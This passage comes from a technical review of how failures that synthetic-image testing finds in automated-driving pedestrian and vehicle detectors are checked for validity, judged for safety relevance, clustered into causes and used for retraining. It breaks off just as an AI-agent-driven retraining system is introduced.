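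Testers can therefore reasonably let a second detector accept cases but not reject them. If it finds 60% of the 19 pedestrians whom the first detector missed in the opening example, the tester can accept about 11 cases automatically. The other 58 are 50 images without a pedestrian and 8 with a pedestrian whom both detectors missed. Rejecting all 58 would discard the hardest pedestrians in the test, and a person could check these images in a few minutes.

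The same rule applies to a vision-language model, which Detect already uses to check labels. The question should be open, such as "what is in the marked area?", because a model may be biased towards answering yes when asked whether there is a pedestrian. According to Song and colleagues, common problems of generative AI in testing automated driving include poor performance on under-represented data and on complex, specialised tasks. Failing cases often involve such data, so a model that agrees with people on ordinary images may not agree with them on failing cases.

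### Distance from the training data

Another kind of automated check measures how much an image resembles the detector's training data. The two validators in Riccio and Tonella's study use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The network rebuilds an image badly if it differs from the images the network was trained on, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike the training data.

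SelfOracle and DAIV set their thresholds differently. The tester chooses what share of normal images SelfOracle may wrongly reject, such as 1%, and gets the threshold from a curve fitted to the errors on the training images. DAIV needs both normal images and images that clearly don't belong, such as cars for an animal classifier. It uses the threshold that best separates the two groups, so the choice of unsuitable images affects which tests it accepts.

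The validators matched human judgments 78% of the time and did worse on visually complex images, which suggests they would struggle with street scenes. They also have a basic weakness when the important object is small. If the generator leaves out a distant pedestrian, the autoencoder can easily rebuild the ordinary empty road that results. The validator would then accept all 50 of the generator's mistakes in the opening example.

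A tester can also restrict the search from the start, so that it never leaves the range of familiar images. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, put a generative model M in front of the network f. Instead of searching over pixels, they searched over the model's input z for a failure of

f(M(z)), with every number in z between −c and c.

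Every test is then an image that M can generate, and a smaller c keeps the images closer to the most typical ones. Toledo and colleagues trained 93 such models. They used 91 with a classifier of small pictures of clothing and two with DroNet, a network that steers a drone from camera images. The two DroNet models were an autoencoder and a generative adversarial network. DroNet had ten requirements, and the researchers searched five times for a violation of each. One requirement was that the drone must not turn sharply if the network's estimate of the collision risk is low.

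| | No model | Autoencoder | Adversarial network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements violated, out of 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Searches that found a violation, out of 50 | 50 | 28 | 9 |

When no generative model restricted the search, the failing images looked like random noise. When one did, they contained roads, trees and horizons, although the autoencoder's images were blurry and the adversarial network's had fewer recognisable road features. Toledo and colleagues also measured how well a separate autoencoder could rebuild each image, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Failing images from the unrestricted search scored at most 0.11, while those from the restricted searches scored at least 0.42.

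That score is also circular, because one autoencoder scores the output of another. In the clothing experiment, the failing images that the models generated tended to score higher than real test photographs. So the score favors images that are easy to rebuild, which aren't necessarily realistic.

Toledo and colleagues argue that a failure is likely to be invalid if the search finds it only when it isn't restricted to images from a generative model. This is convincing for images of noise. But when they tested the same network against the same requirements with two different models, the search found violations of six requirements with one model and two with the other. At least part of that difference must come from which images each model can generate and how easy the model is to search, so not finding a failure with a model is weak evidence that it can't happen in reality.

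### Would the detector fail on a real image?

An image can show the right pedestrian in the right place and still make the detector fail only because the image is synthetic. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* calls such a result a false alarm. The opposite error is false confidence, when a detector passes in simulation but would fail on the road. Reviewing failing cases can't reveal false confidence, so the tester should also inspect a sample of the cases the detector passed.

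Of the review's 235 studies of the gap, only 61 measure more than one of the following: sensor data or perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. The others may show that synthetic images differ from real ones, but they give little indication of whether the difference would change a test's result.

Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, set out exactly what it could mean for a synthetic image to be faithful. Let W(s) be the set of all real images that match the scene description s. The generated image has output-value fidelity if at least one real image x in W(s) satisfies

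D(f(g(s)), f(x)) ≤ ε.

One measure of fidelity is whether the detector gives nearly the same output for the generated image as for some real image of the same scene. Input-value fidelity compares the images' pixels, and latent-feature fidelity compares values inside the network. Cheng and colleagues prove that similar pixels guarantee similar outputs only if the detector is robust to pixel changes of that size, so a photorealistic image may still cause a failure that a real image would not.

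Their fourth kind, safety-aware fidelity, compares only the parts of the output that matter for safety. Suppose one pedestrian is 40 metres ahead and another is 200 metres ahead. If the detector finds both in a real photograph but misses the distant one in the generated image, the image is still faithful enough for testing emergency braking at 50 km/h. If it misses the near pedestrian in the generated image but finds that pedestrian in every matching photograph, the image isn't faithful.

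Cheng and colleagues used four synthetic versions of KITTI, a collection of real driving images. They adjusted a generator's settings so that its images reproduced more of the detector's safety-relevant errors. The best settings for reproducing errors were not always the best for other kinds of fidelity, so the most realistic generator may not be the most useful for testing. The result also depends on the detector, so a new detector may need different settings.

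One matching photograph with the same failure satisfies the definition, but it shows only that the failure can happen, not how often. In practice, the tester has only a small part of W(s), so the closest available photograph may be less similar than the closest one that could exist. When the check is wrong, it is therefore more likely to reject a faithful image than to accept an unfaithful one.

### Finding the same scene in recorded data

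*Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that searches labelled recordings for members of W(s). The tester describes the failing scene as a Scenic program, and the algorithm checks whether that program could have produced the objects in each label. It checks the camera car's position first, then its direction, then the next object's position, and so on. As soon as one value is impossible, it tries another way of matching the objects to the program, and it rejects the label if none works.

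Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm by having it search 700 nuScenes images for five traffic scenes. For the first scene, a pedestrian at a junction, three people agreed on 42 matching images. The algorithm found those and 16 more. Eight were real matches that the people had missed. The other eight were wrong because the labels placed a pedestrian in the junction who was actually on the pavement. The algorithm also found two images of the camera car driving against the traffic, a scene for which the people had agreed on no matches.

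The algorithm took between 7 and 40 minutes per scene, while a person took about an hour for all five scenes, so the algorithm saved labour but not time. If nobody knows which labelled object corresponds to which object in the program, the running time grows exponentially with the number of objects, so crowded streets are difficult.

For the pedestrian in the braking example, the tester could search for someone in the lane between 38 and 42 metres ahead, facing across the road. The labels in Kim and colleagues' experiment contained only the position, direction and class of each object, so a person would have to pick out the images with dark coats and low sun. The tester would then run the detector on those images. Kim and colleagues tested only the search and didn't run a detector on the matches.

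A detector failure on a matching photograph is strong evidence that the simulated failure is real. Success is harder to interpret, because even if the detector succeeds on all 20 of 20 independent matches, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate in such scenes is still about 14%. Frames from the same drive provide even less evidence because they resemble each other.

Finding no matching images doesn't show that a scene is impossible. The algorithm and the people agreed that none of the 700 images showed a car cutting in from the right, but up to about 0.4% of similar images could still contain that scene. Kim and colleagues suggest using empty results to decide what to record next, which is more sensible than rejecting the case because of them.

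### The same output for different reasons

A network may give the same output for a real image and a synthetic copy but rely on different parts of each. For example, a steering network could follow the lane markings in the photograph and an artefact in the sky in the copy. Matching outputs on that pair would then be weak evidence that the outputs will match on another. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for such differences.

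For each image, they search for a small change to the pixels that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The places where the pixels change most form a map of the evidence that matters to the network. They average each map over a 16 by 16 grid and calculate

(1/256) Σ (M_real − M_synthetic)²,

where M is the map's value in each cell. A large result means that the network relies on different evidence in the two images, or relies on the same evidence to a different degree.

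To check that the method can detect a known wrong reason for a network's output, Safaei and colleagues retrained two copies of a steering network on images with a small patch in the top left corner. For the first copy, the brightness of the patch indicated the correct steering angle and the road did not. For the second, the patch did not help predict the angle. On 60 new images, the two copies' outputs matched the original network's equally well. But the first copy's map put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance, compared with 0.7 times for the second. The first copy's map was also about twice as far from the original network's map as the second copy's was.

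In the main experiment, ten generators each drew 96 scenes for which a real photograph existed. Safaei and colleagues ran three networks on the images, one for steering, one for marking the drivable area and one for marking lane lines. In 426 of the resulting 2,880 cases (14.8%), the image and the output both looked faithful, but the network relied on clearly different evidence. If looking faithful and relying on different evidence were unrelated, the expected share would be 13.5%, or about 389 cases.

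The excess over chance is therefore small, and the percentage depends on how the researchers ranked and divided the cases. More importantly, the percentage was not well below chance, as it would be if similar images and outputs were a good sign that a network was using the same evidence. The rank correlation between output agreement and difference in evidence was also weak, ranging from −0.14 to 0.22 for the three networks.

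The maps are uncertain. When Safaei and colleagues measured the evidence with a second method, its ranking of the cases had a correlation of 0.87 with the first method's for the drivable-area network, but only 0.13 and 0.11 for the other two networks. The patch experiment also worked only for the steering network. A large difference is therefore a reason to inspect a case, but a small one doesn't prove that the case is valid.

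Safaei and colleagues haven't applied the method to object detectors. On a 16 by 16 grid, each cell of SMIRK's image would measure 47 by 30 pixels, so the pedestrian would have less than half the area of one cell. The method also needs a real photograph of the same scene, which a newly generated failing case doesn't have. For now, the method is more useful for choosing a generator. Before searching for failures, the tester can have the generator copy recorded scenes and compare the maps.

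### What a strict filter discards

Every check that removes unrealistic images may also remove rare ones. Toledo and colleagues' clothing experiment shows this trade-off. With one of their models and c set to 0.25, 25 of 100 searches found a failure, and the images had a median similarity score of 0.80. Raising c to 1.25 increased the number of searches that found a failure to 95 but lowered the median score to 0.68. A tester who saw only the similarity scores would choose the stricter setting, 0.25, and miss most of the failures.

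A filter can reject every scene of a rare kind even when its overall rate of wrong rejections is low. If 0.5% of the training images show snow, SelfOracle could reject all of them and stay within a 1% limit. The tester would then have no snow scenes left, although snow may be within the operational design domain. Filters that rely on a detector's output, such as those in DESIGNATE and CriticalScenes, carry a similar risk.

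It is better to reject a case only for a definite fault, such as overlapping objects or a missing pedestrian, and to use distance from the training data to decide which cases a person should inspect first. If there are too many cases to inspect them all, the tester can inspect a random sample of the rejected ones. Suppose a filter rejects 300 cases and a person finds 5 valid cases in a random sample of 50. The filter has probably discarded about 30 valid tests, although with such a small sample the true number could be from about 10 to 65.

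## Does the failure matter to the driving function?

A valid failure is relevant if it can lead the vehicle to violate a safety requirement, such as not hitting a pedestrian. If the vehicle's only response is to brake, the tester can often decide this by working out how much room the car needs to stop:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a),

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car covers 6.9 metres before it starts to brake and 12.1 metres while braking. It needs about 19 metres in all.

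Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian at 60 metres but finds them at 30. The car stops 11 metres short of them, so the miss is harmless. In SMIRK the miss at 60 metres could not have mattered, because the radar starts the detector only four seconds before a collision, which is about 56 metres away at 50 km/h. If the detector doesn't find the pedestrian until 15 metres, the car is still doing about 29 km/h when it reaches them, so the failure matters. The detector can completely miss a pedestrian behind a crash barrier, out of the car's path, without affecting the braking. Missing a pedestrian behind a row of parked cars could matter, because people step out between them.

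The tester needs the true distance from the scene description to reach these verdicts, because the box alone doesn't determine it. In the earlier pinhole camera example, an adult at 25 metres and a child at 17 metres had the same 70-pixel box. If the detector first finds each of them at that size, the car stops 6 metres in front of the adult but hits the child at about 20 km/h.

A single image often can't show whether a failure matters, because most vehicles track objects from one frame to the next. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Its tracker drops the vehicle after nine misses in a row, and five more lead to a crash. If the detector missed 10% of frames at random, 14 misses in a row would be extraordinarily rare. But misses tend to cluster because their cause, such as a pedestrian's dark coat, can persist across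 frames. After finding a failure in one image, the tester should therefore generate the frames that follow it.

### Searching only where perception makes a difference

The stopping-distance formula leaves out other sensors, the tracker and the planner. To include them, the tester has to simulate the whole vehicle. Nobody can do that for every possible image, because there are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels.

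*Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) describes compositional falsification, a method that analyses the vehicle and the network separately and then combines the results.

1. Replace the network with an imaginary one that is always right. Simulate the vehicle in many environments, such as different speeds and distances, and call the set of safe ones U⁺.
2. Repeat this with a network that is always wrong, and call the set of safe environments U⁻.
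3. Subtract the second set from the first. The result, U⁺ \ U⁻, is the region of uncertainty.
4. Search for errors of the real network, but only on images from this region.
5. Put each error back into the simulation of the whole vehicle. If the vehicle violates the requirement, the failure is relevant. If not, update the region and continue.

Outside the region of uncertainty, the vehicle is either safe even if the network is always wrong, or unsafe even if it is always right. In both cases the network's output doesn't determine whether the vehicle is safe, so there is no reason to search there.

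Suppose the car in the braking example also has a short-range lidar that triggers the brakes, with the same delay, for anything within 30 metres. At 70 km/h, the car needs about 33 metres to stop.

| Speed | Safe if the camera detector is always right | Safe if it is always wrong | Region of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | Pedestrian appears more than 19 m away | Pedestrian appears more than 19 m away | Empty |
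| 70 km/h | Pedestrian appears more than 33 m away | Never | Pedestrian appears more than 33 m away |

At 50 km/h, the lidar always reacts in time to prevent a collision if the camera detector misses something, but at 70 km/h it reacts too late. A tester working backwards would therefore start from outputs such as "one pedestrian, 40 metres ahead" at 70 km/h and ignore misses at 50 km/h.

### The emergency-braking case

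*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) applies the method to a simulated braking system. The car approaches a stationary vehicle from up to 60 metres away at up to 40 mph (64 km/h) and must not hit it. A radar measures distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on an image classifier to recognise the vehicle and issue a warning.

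The classifier was AlexNet, an early image network. It tended to miss vehicles in the middle of the road, so the researchers looked for these misses inside the region of uncertainty and simulated the consequences. The table gives each run's robustness, which measures the safety margin and is negative if the car crashes.

| Initial speed | Initial distance | Robustness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
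| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | Collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | Collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | Collision |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | No collision |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | No collision |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | No collision |

At 24 or 25 mph, the car crashed from 40 metres but not from 35 or 45, so a tester who judged these cases by distance would have got some wrong. To check that the classifier caused the crashes, the researchers moved the vehicle sideways to a place where AlexNet recognised it. At 27 mph and 45 metres, this raised the robustness from −23.86 to 9.09 and prevented the collision.

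The 2018 paper contrasts two images that another classifier, Inception-v3, got wrong. In one, the vehicle ahead is too far away to be a hazard. In the other, it is slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough that missing it could make the car violate its safe distance. But failing to detect a nearby vehicle doesn't always matter. In the 2017 experiments, Inception-v3 also missed a vehicle 4.88 metres away, but at that distance the system uses the radar and ignores the classifier. At 4 mph or more, the car would have crashed from that distance whatever the classifier reported.

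In a second experiment, the car had to stop for cows and relied on a camera alone. When the researchers tried misclassified images in simulation, most led to a collision. Without a second sensor, far more of the network's errors affect the car's driving.

The method is harder to apply to a detector, because an object list can be wrong in many ways. An imaginary detector that never reports anything reveals the danger of misses, but it can't cause ghost braking. Small position errors can also be dangerous, as the searches by Sadeghi and colleagues showed. The tester should therefore repeat the pessimistic analysis for each type of error, because if the region is too small, relevant failures will be dismissed.

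### Errors that leave the decision unchanged

A simulation can show that an error was harmless without showing why. Fränzle and Hein (2024), in *Safer Than Perception*, give a logical explanation for vehicles that carry out a risky manoeuvre only if a condition, called a guard, is true. An error is irrelevant to the manoeuvre if the guard has the same truth value for the detected objects as for the real ones.

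In their example, a car may have to enter the oncoming lane to get round an obstacle. The guard is

necessary ∧ safe,

where ∧ means "and". The first part is true if any kind of obstacle blocks the car's own lane. The second is true if there are no pedestrians, cars or motorcycles in the relevant part of the oncoming lane. The table applies this guard to four possible errors.

| Error | Effect on the guard | Consequence |
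|---|---|---|
| The detector labels a tyre in the car's lane as a rubbish bin | None, because both are obstacles | None |
| It misses one of two oncoming cars | None, because the other car still makes the manoeuvre unsafe | None |
| It misses the only oncoming motorcycle | Changes from false to true | The car pulls out in front of the motorcycle |
| It reports a car in an empty oncoming lane | Changes from true to false | The car waits unnecessarily |

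SMIRK's braking rule works in a similar way, so a box a few pixels too far to the side doesn't change the decision.

Engineers can also rewrite a guard so that fewer errors affect it. Fränzle and Hein divide the road ahead into 15 cells and assume that any relevant flat obstacle covers at least six of them. The rules "at least one cell is occupied" and "at least six cells are occupied" are then equivalent for a perfect detector but differ greatly for an imperfect one. Suppose the detector wrongly reports an obstacle in 20% of empty cells and correctly reports one in 85% of occupied cells. On an empty road, the first rule raises a false alarm 96.5% of the time and the second 6.1%. But the second rule detects only 83.4% of obstacles that cover exactly six cells, while the first detects practically all of them.

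So a false alarm in one cell is relevant under the first rule but usually irrelevant under the second, even with the same detector. The figures assume that errors in different cells are independent. A detector that falsely reports a whole car would fill many cells at once, so the real improvement is probably smaller. Fränzle and Hein had no experimental results yet. Their account also fits yes-or-no decisions better than continuous ones. For example, a position error may not change the decision to brake but still make the car brake too gently.

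### Eleven bad endings in Apollo

Testing a complete driving system shows how detection errors combine with the rest of the system. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving system. Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically altered inputs. Starting from ten scenes with one obstacle each, their tool added, removed, swapped, moved or turned obstacles, or changed their speed. It kept changes that activated new neurons in Apollo's networks or, in a quarter of the runs, changes that increased the number of undetected obstacles.

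The tool generated 1,200 runs of five seconds each. Detection was often poor. In a typical run with camera and lidar combined and the search guided by neurons, Apollo detected the pedestrians in only about 30% of frames, compared with 80% for vehicles. The researchers then chose runs in which the undetected or falsely detected obstacles were numerous, close to the car or near its path, and extended those runs to 45 seconds.

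Eleven of the 1,200 runs ended badly. The paper describes eight collisions, one unnecessary stop and four cases in which the car missed its destination. That makes 13, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The count of eleven collisions is a minimum, because most runs stopped after five seconds and some of them might have ended in a collision later. The data therefore don't show that fewer than 1% of the runs contained a relevant failure. The runs also all used a single map, and the neuron-guided runs had at most three obstacles each.

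The causes of the failures are more informative than their number. In one run, Apollo never detected a deer crossing the road and hit it. When the researchers replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, there was no collision. In another run, Apollo detected a pedestrian in about 45% of frames during the four seconds before the crash, and reliably only in the last half-second. During one of the gaps in detection, it planned a new path that ignored the pedestrian. In the runs where the car didn't reach its destination, Apollo detected a pedestrian late, slowed down and then followed them instead of waiting, which took the car off its planned path. A better planner might have prevented this despite the late detection.

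A tester should therefore repeat each bad run with the true object list in place of the detector's output. If the car still crashes, the planner or another component is at fault. Such crashes may be common. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which failures of the driving policy, the software that decides how to drive, had a dominant effect on safety. Late detection caused a crash only if the detector and the policy both failed on the same hazard, which was unlikely at the assumed failure rates.

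### Measuring the effect on a planner

Simulating every failure for 45 seconds takes time. A shortcut is to give a planner the true object list and the detector's list, and compare the two plans. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a network to predict where a car will drive, given the map and the objects around it. For each moment in the next few seconds, the network outputs a probability for every 30-centimetre square near the car. Their metric, PKL, is

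PKL = Σ_Δ Σ_x P_Δ(x) × log[P_Δ(x) / Q_Δ(x)],

where P_Δ(x) is the probability that the car will be in square x after time Δ if the network receives the true objects, and Q_Δ(x) is the same probability for the detected objects. If the two lists are identical, PKL is zero.

Suppose there are only two possible plans, driving on and stopping. Given the true objects, the planner assigns these plans probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the detector falsely detects a car straight ahead, the probabilities change to 10% and 90%, and the formula gives 1.76. If it falsely detects a pedestrian far from the road, they change to 88% and 12%, and the formula gives 0.002. Both errors are single false positives, so an ordinary count would weight them equally.

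Philion and colleagues found similar contrasts in real data. One detector's worst mistake, according to PKL, was a false vehicle directly ahead that made it look as if a truck were moving backwards. In one of its best-scoring scenes, it detected several pedestrians who weren't there while the car was waiting at a traffic light. They also removed the true objects from a scene one at a time and calculated PKL after each removal. This gave a ranking of possible misses for testers, and the most important object was not always the nearest.

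They then showed people pairs of error sets on which PKL and the nuScenes detection score disagreed, and asked which set was more dangerous. People agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. This supports the metric, but some comments suggested that not everyone had understood the task.

In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) scored all entries to the nuScenes detection challenge with PKL. The scores correlated only somewhat with mAP, and traffic density, speed, bends and junctions affected the two metrics differently.

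PKL measures how much the plan changes, not whether it becomes more dangerous, so an unnecessary stop on an empty road may score as badly as a failure to stop for a child. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) adds that PKL scores depend on the planner's training method and data, and that their size is hard to interpret.

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) raises further doubts. Schreier, Renz and colleagues put 16 detectors into the same driving system, ran each on 36 simulated routes and counted the collisions. The table shows how strongly several scores correlated with the number of collisions.

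| Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|
| Average precision, with more weight on nearby objects | 0.955 |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.907 |
| Ordinary average precision | 0.903 |
| Average distance between the planner's two paths | 0.770 |
| Distance between the ends of the two paths | 0.653 |

The planner-based scores did worst, even though they used the planner that drove the car. With only 16 detectors, chance may explain part of the gap, and the researchers tested neither PKL nor a second planner. The experiment also compared whole detectors, while triage deals with individual failures. Average precision can rank detectors well because poor detectors tend to make more errors of every kind, but it can't distinguish a harmless miss from a dangerous one.

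### Measures that need no planner

Several newer measures replace the planner with geometry or simple physics. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts only objects that are not hidden and significantly affect the planned motion. It compares the corners of boxes instead of their centres, since a car needs to know where the edge of an obstacle is. *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together, since if the vehicle wrongly places a parked car in its own lane, the error may be in the lane markings rather than the box.

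Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard the car would have to brake because of an error. For an object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

a = Δv² / [2(R − Δv × t)],

where R is the distance, Δv is the closing speed and t is the delay. For a miss, they take the highest value while the miss lasts. If the car misses a stationary pedestrian until 30 metres at 50 km/h, their delay of 0.3 seconds gives 3.7 m/s². A delay of 0.5 seconds gives 4.2. Their limit for a critical miss is 4, so the delay alone changes the verdict.

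The score for a false positive is the average braking it required multiplied by the duration. A phantom object that required 1.46 m/s² for 12 seconds scored 17.5 m/s, more than one that required 6.4 m/s² for 1.5 seconds. These scores are not real losses of speed. The highest was 200 m/s, or 720 km/h, which is possible only because the car in the recording never reacts to the phantom, so the score keeps growing.

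Across three detection systems and two collections of recorded drives, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the chosen limits. That range depends heavily on a preliminary check of whether a collision is possible. The main check tests whether the two vehicles could meet within five seconds if they braked, accelerated or swerved moderately. It ignores lanes and let through 98% of the missed objects. In nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars classed as critical were not in the recording car's path. A stricter check, which uses only one predicted path for each vehicle, reduced the critical misses from 2,946 to 47, but it can wrongly exclude a vehicle that is about to turn. Kaul and colleagues recommend the method for finding candidates, not for certifying a vehicle.

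*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler idea for position errors. From the car's viewpoint, the detected box should cover the whole object and be no further away than it. Suppose a truck is 20 metres ahead, and one detector places it at 18 metres and another at 22. The errors are the same size, but only the second overstates how much room the car has. The score is the share of the object that the box covers, multiplied by a factor that falls below 1 if the box is too far away.

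In the group's earlier simulations, a combination of this score and the nuScenes detection score correlated with the collision rate at 0.925, compared with 0.806 for the nuScenes score alone and 0.699 for mAP. The correlation for mAP is much lower than in the experiment by Schreier and colleagues, so such correlations depend strongly on the vehicles and simulators used.

### When a harmless failure becomes relevant

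All these verdicts depend on conditions that can change. At 50 km/h on a dry road, the car can stop for the pedestrian detected at 30 metres. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 31 metres and hits them. In the emergency-braking case, the classifier's misses at close range would matter if the manufacturer removed the radar. Philion and colleagues point out that false pedestrians on the pavement may matter to an automated taxi looking for its passenger. The choice of simulator can also matter, as it did for snow in the 2025 perturbation benchmark.

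A failure that a tester dismisses today may therefore become dangerous after a software update. This is a good reason to keep harmless failures on record, but triage is still useful. Instead of labelling a failure "irrelevant", the tester can record the limits within which it is harmless. For the pedestrian found at 30 metres, the limit is about 66 km/h if the car brakes at 8 m/s² and 49 km/h if it brakes at 4 m/s². If the manufacturer later approves the system for 80 km/h, the tester can find the case with a simple search.

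The region of uncertainty is also useful after an update to the planner or another sensor. The tester can recalculate it without the detector or any images, because both analyses use an imaginary network. Only the dismissed failures inside the new region need another full simulation. This saves a lot of time. Schreier and colleagues needed three days to run one detector through their driving benchmark and about four minutes to calculate the offline scores.

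Measures that don't use a planner are less sensitive to updates, but they still depend on speed and on assumptions about braking. They also retain many harmless failures, so they are suitable as a first filter as long as the tester simulates the remaining cases.

A harmless failure can also help the tester find a dangerous one. If the detector misses a pedestrian at 60 metres because of a dark coat, it may also miss them at 25 metres. The tester can use the scene description to move the same pedestrian closer, a few metres at a time, and rerun the detector each time. If the detector finds the pedestrian at every distance below 50 metres, the weakness is harmless at this speed. If it still misses them at 19 metres, the tester has found a failure that matters to the driving function.

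## What can be done with the failures that remain, and what do they prove?

A search can leave the tester with a thousand valid, relevant failures with only a few causes. If 600 of them show a pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a low sun, the engineers need that description rather than 600 images. Once they know the causes, they can retrain the detector or use the failures in a safety argument.

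### From a thousand images to a few causes

The simplest way to look for causes is to count the features that failing scenes share. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, did this for SqueezeDet with a generator that pastes up to three cars onto pictures of roads. They tabulated the settings of 500 failing images and looked for frequent combinations. A white car facing away from the camera on a forest road, with the other cars facing the camera, appeared 13 times. They concluded that SqueezeDet does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads.

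That conclusion also depends on how common the combination is among all the generated images. The thirteen images are 2.6% of the failures. If 2.6% of all generated images show the same combination, SqueezeDet fails on it no more often than it does on average. The tester therefore has to compare the failing scenes with those the detector handled correctly.

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) automated this comparison in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*. They started from a Scenic program and narrowed it to the part where SqueezeDet fails.

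1. Draw 950 scenes from the program, render them in Grand Theft Auto V and run the detector.
2. Mark an image as correct if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is above 0.8.
3. Look for a short rule about the scene settings that predicts the incorrect images. One method, a decision tree, splits the scenes by one setting at a time. Another, called anchors, starts from a single scene and looks for a few conditions that make the same result very likely in similar scenes.
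4. Add the rule to the program as a requirement, draw 500 new scenes and measure how often the detector fails.

The table shows the best rule for each of four programs.

| Scene | Failing share, original program | Failing share, narrowed program |
|---|---|---|
| A car sticks out over a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car partly hides another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merge, with the sun ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% |
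| One car cuts in while an oncoming car crosses the centre line | 10.4% | 57.3% |

In the first scene, the rule required the car to be one particular model, no more than 8.84 metres away and on one side of a fixed line. The distance limit is surprising because close cars should be easier to detect. The line is defined by a map coordinate, so that part of the rule does not apply to other streets.

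These rules are good at producing more failures but explain few of the original ones. On held-out scenes, they covered very few of the failures and sometimes none. The rule for the fourth scene specifies three car models and three ranges of colour. If the program draws models and colours evenly, only about one scene in 180,000 meets all six conditions, so the rule can't account for a failure rate of 10.4%.

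Rules are also limited to settings that somebody recorded. In the second scene, the game added pedestrians that were not in the program, and SqueezeDet often labelled them as cars. Kim and colleagues suspect this is why the rules for that scene were weak. A single false alarm in an image with one car lowers the F1 score to 0.67, so the F1 threshold groups false alarms with misses, although the two probably have different causes. For emergency braking, it makes sense to group them separately.

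Even a good rule only describes a correlation. To check for a cause, the tester can change only the coat or the car model in the failing scenes and run the detector again.

### Clustering without a list of settings

Some generators have no readable settings by which to group failures. In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025) instead grouped failures by the numbers inside the generator. They tested classifiers of traffic signs and handwritten digits, not detectors.

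The sign tests use an autoencoder trained on about 39,000 photographs of 43 types of German sign. It reduces each image to 16 numbers. The type of sign is a separate input, so these numbers mostly describe features such as brightness, blur and size. The search starts from random numbers and follows the classifier's gradient for 20 steps, changing each number by at most 0.5. The intended type counts as the right answer, which assumes the sign stays recognisable.

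One classifier failed on 7.8% of random images and 75.9% of the images from the search, a tenfold increase. A better classifier failed on 1.7% of random images and 44.2% of those from the search, a 25-fold increase. For the two classifiers that recognize digits, the search produced about 70 and 75 times as many failures as random sampling.

A clustering algorithm then searched the space of 16 numbers for groups of failures that lie close together, ignoring isolated ones. To check that such clusters reveal real faults, Speth and colleagues planted a fault by training a classifier with wrong labels on the 10% of images with the brightest surroundings. Among this classifier's failures on "no passing" signs, the algorithm found a cluster of 385 images at a distance of 0.41 from the planted fault. The original classifier had no cluster closer than 1.09. When the autoencoder turned the centre of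 the new cluster into an image, it showed a sign with bright surroundings.

The method depends on the autoencoder, which produced only blurred images on a more varied collection of small photographs, so street scenes would be harder still. A tester with a scene description can skip the autoencoder and cluster scenes by their settings, given a way to measure the distance between them. Dreossi and colleagues defined one for their generator. It adds one for each difference in background or car model to the ordinary distance between the numerical settings. Two images with the same road and car models but slightly different car positions were 0.48 apart, and changing the road and one car model gave a distance of 2.

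### Retraining on the failures

Failing cases are convenient training data because they already have labels. In 2018, Dreossi and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on 1,500 generated images. Its precision was 98% on random test images but 62% on images that a random search had picked out as failures. When they added 750 such failures to the training set and retrained the detector, its precision on 750 others rose to 76%. Standard augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs the existing training images, raised it to only 69%.

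They then repeated the cycle. The first round took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They regard the growing effort as an informal measure of assurance. The failures became rarer but no milder: the original detector had a precision of 70% on the first round's failures, while the detector retrained twice had 53% on the failures found next.

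The third round also undid some of the earlier progress. Precision on the first round's failures fell from 86% after two rounds to between 71% and 84% after three, depending on how many new failures were added to the training set. An old weakness can return even if the training set still contains examples of it.

*DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) leaves much of this work to an AI agent. The team used the system to improve StreamPETR, a detector that takes images from six cameras. They split the nuScenes recordings into 700 training scenes and 150 validation scenes. Each round has five steps.

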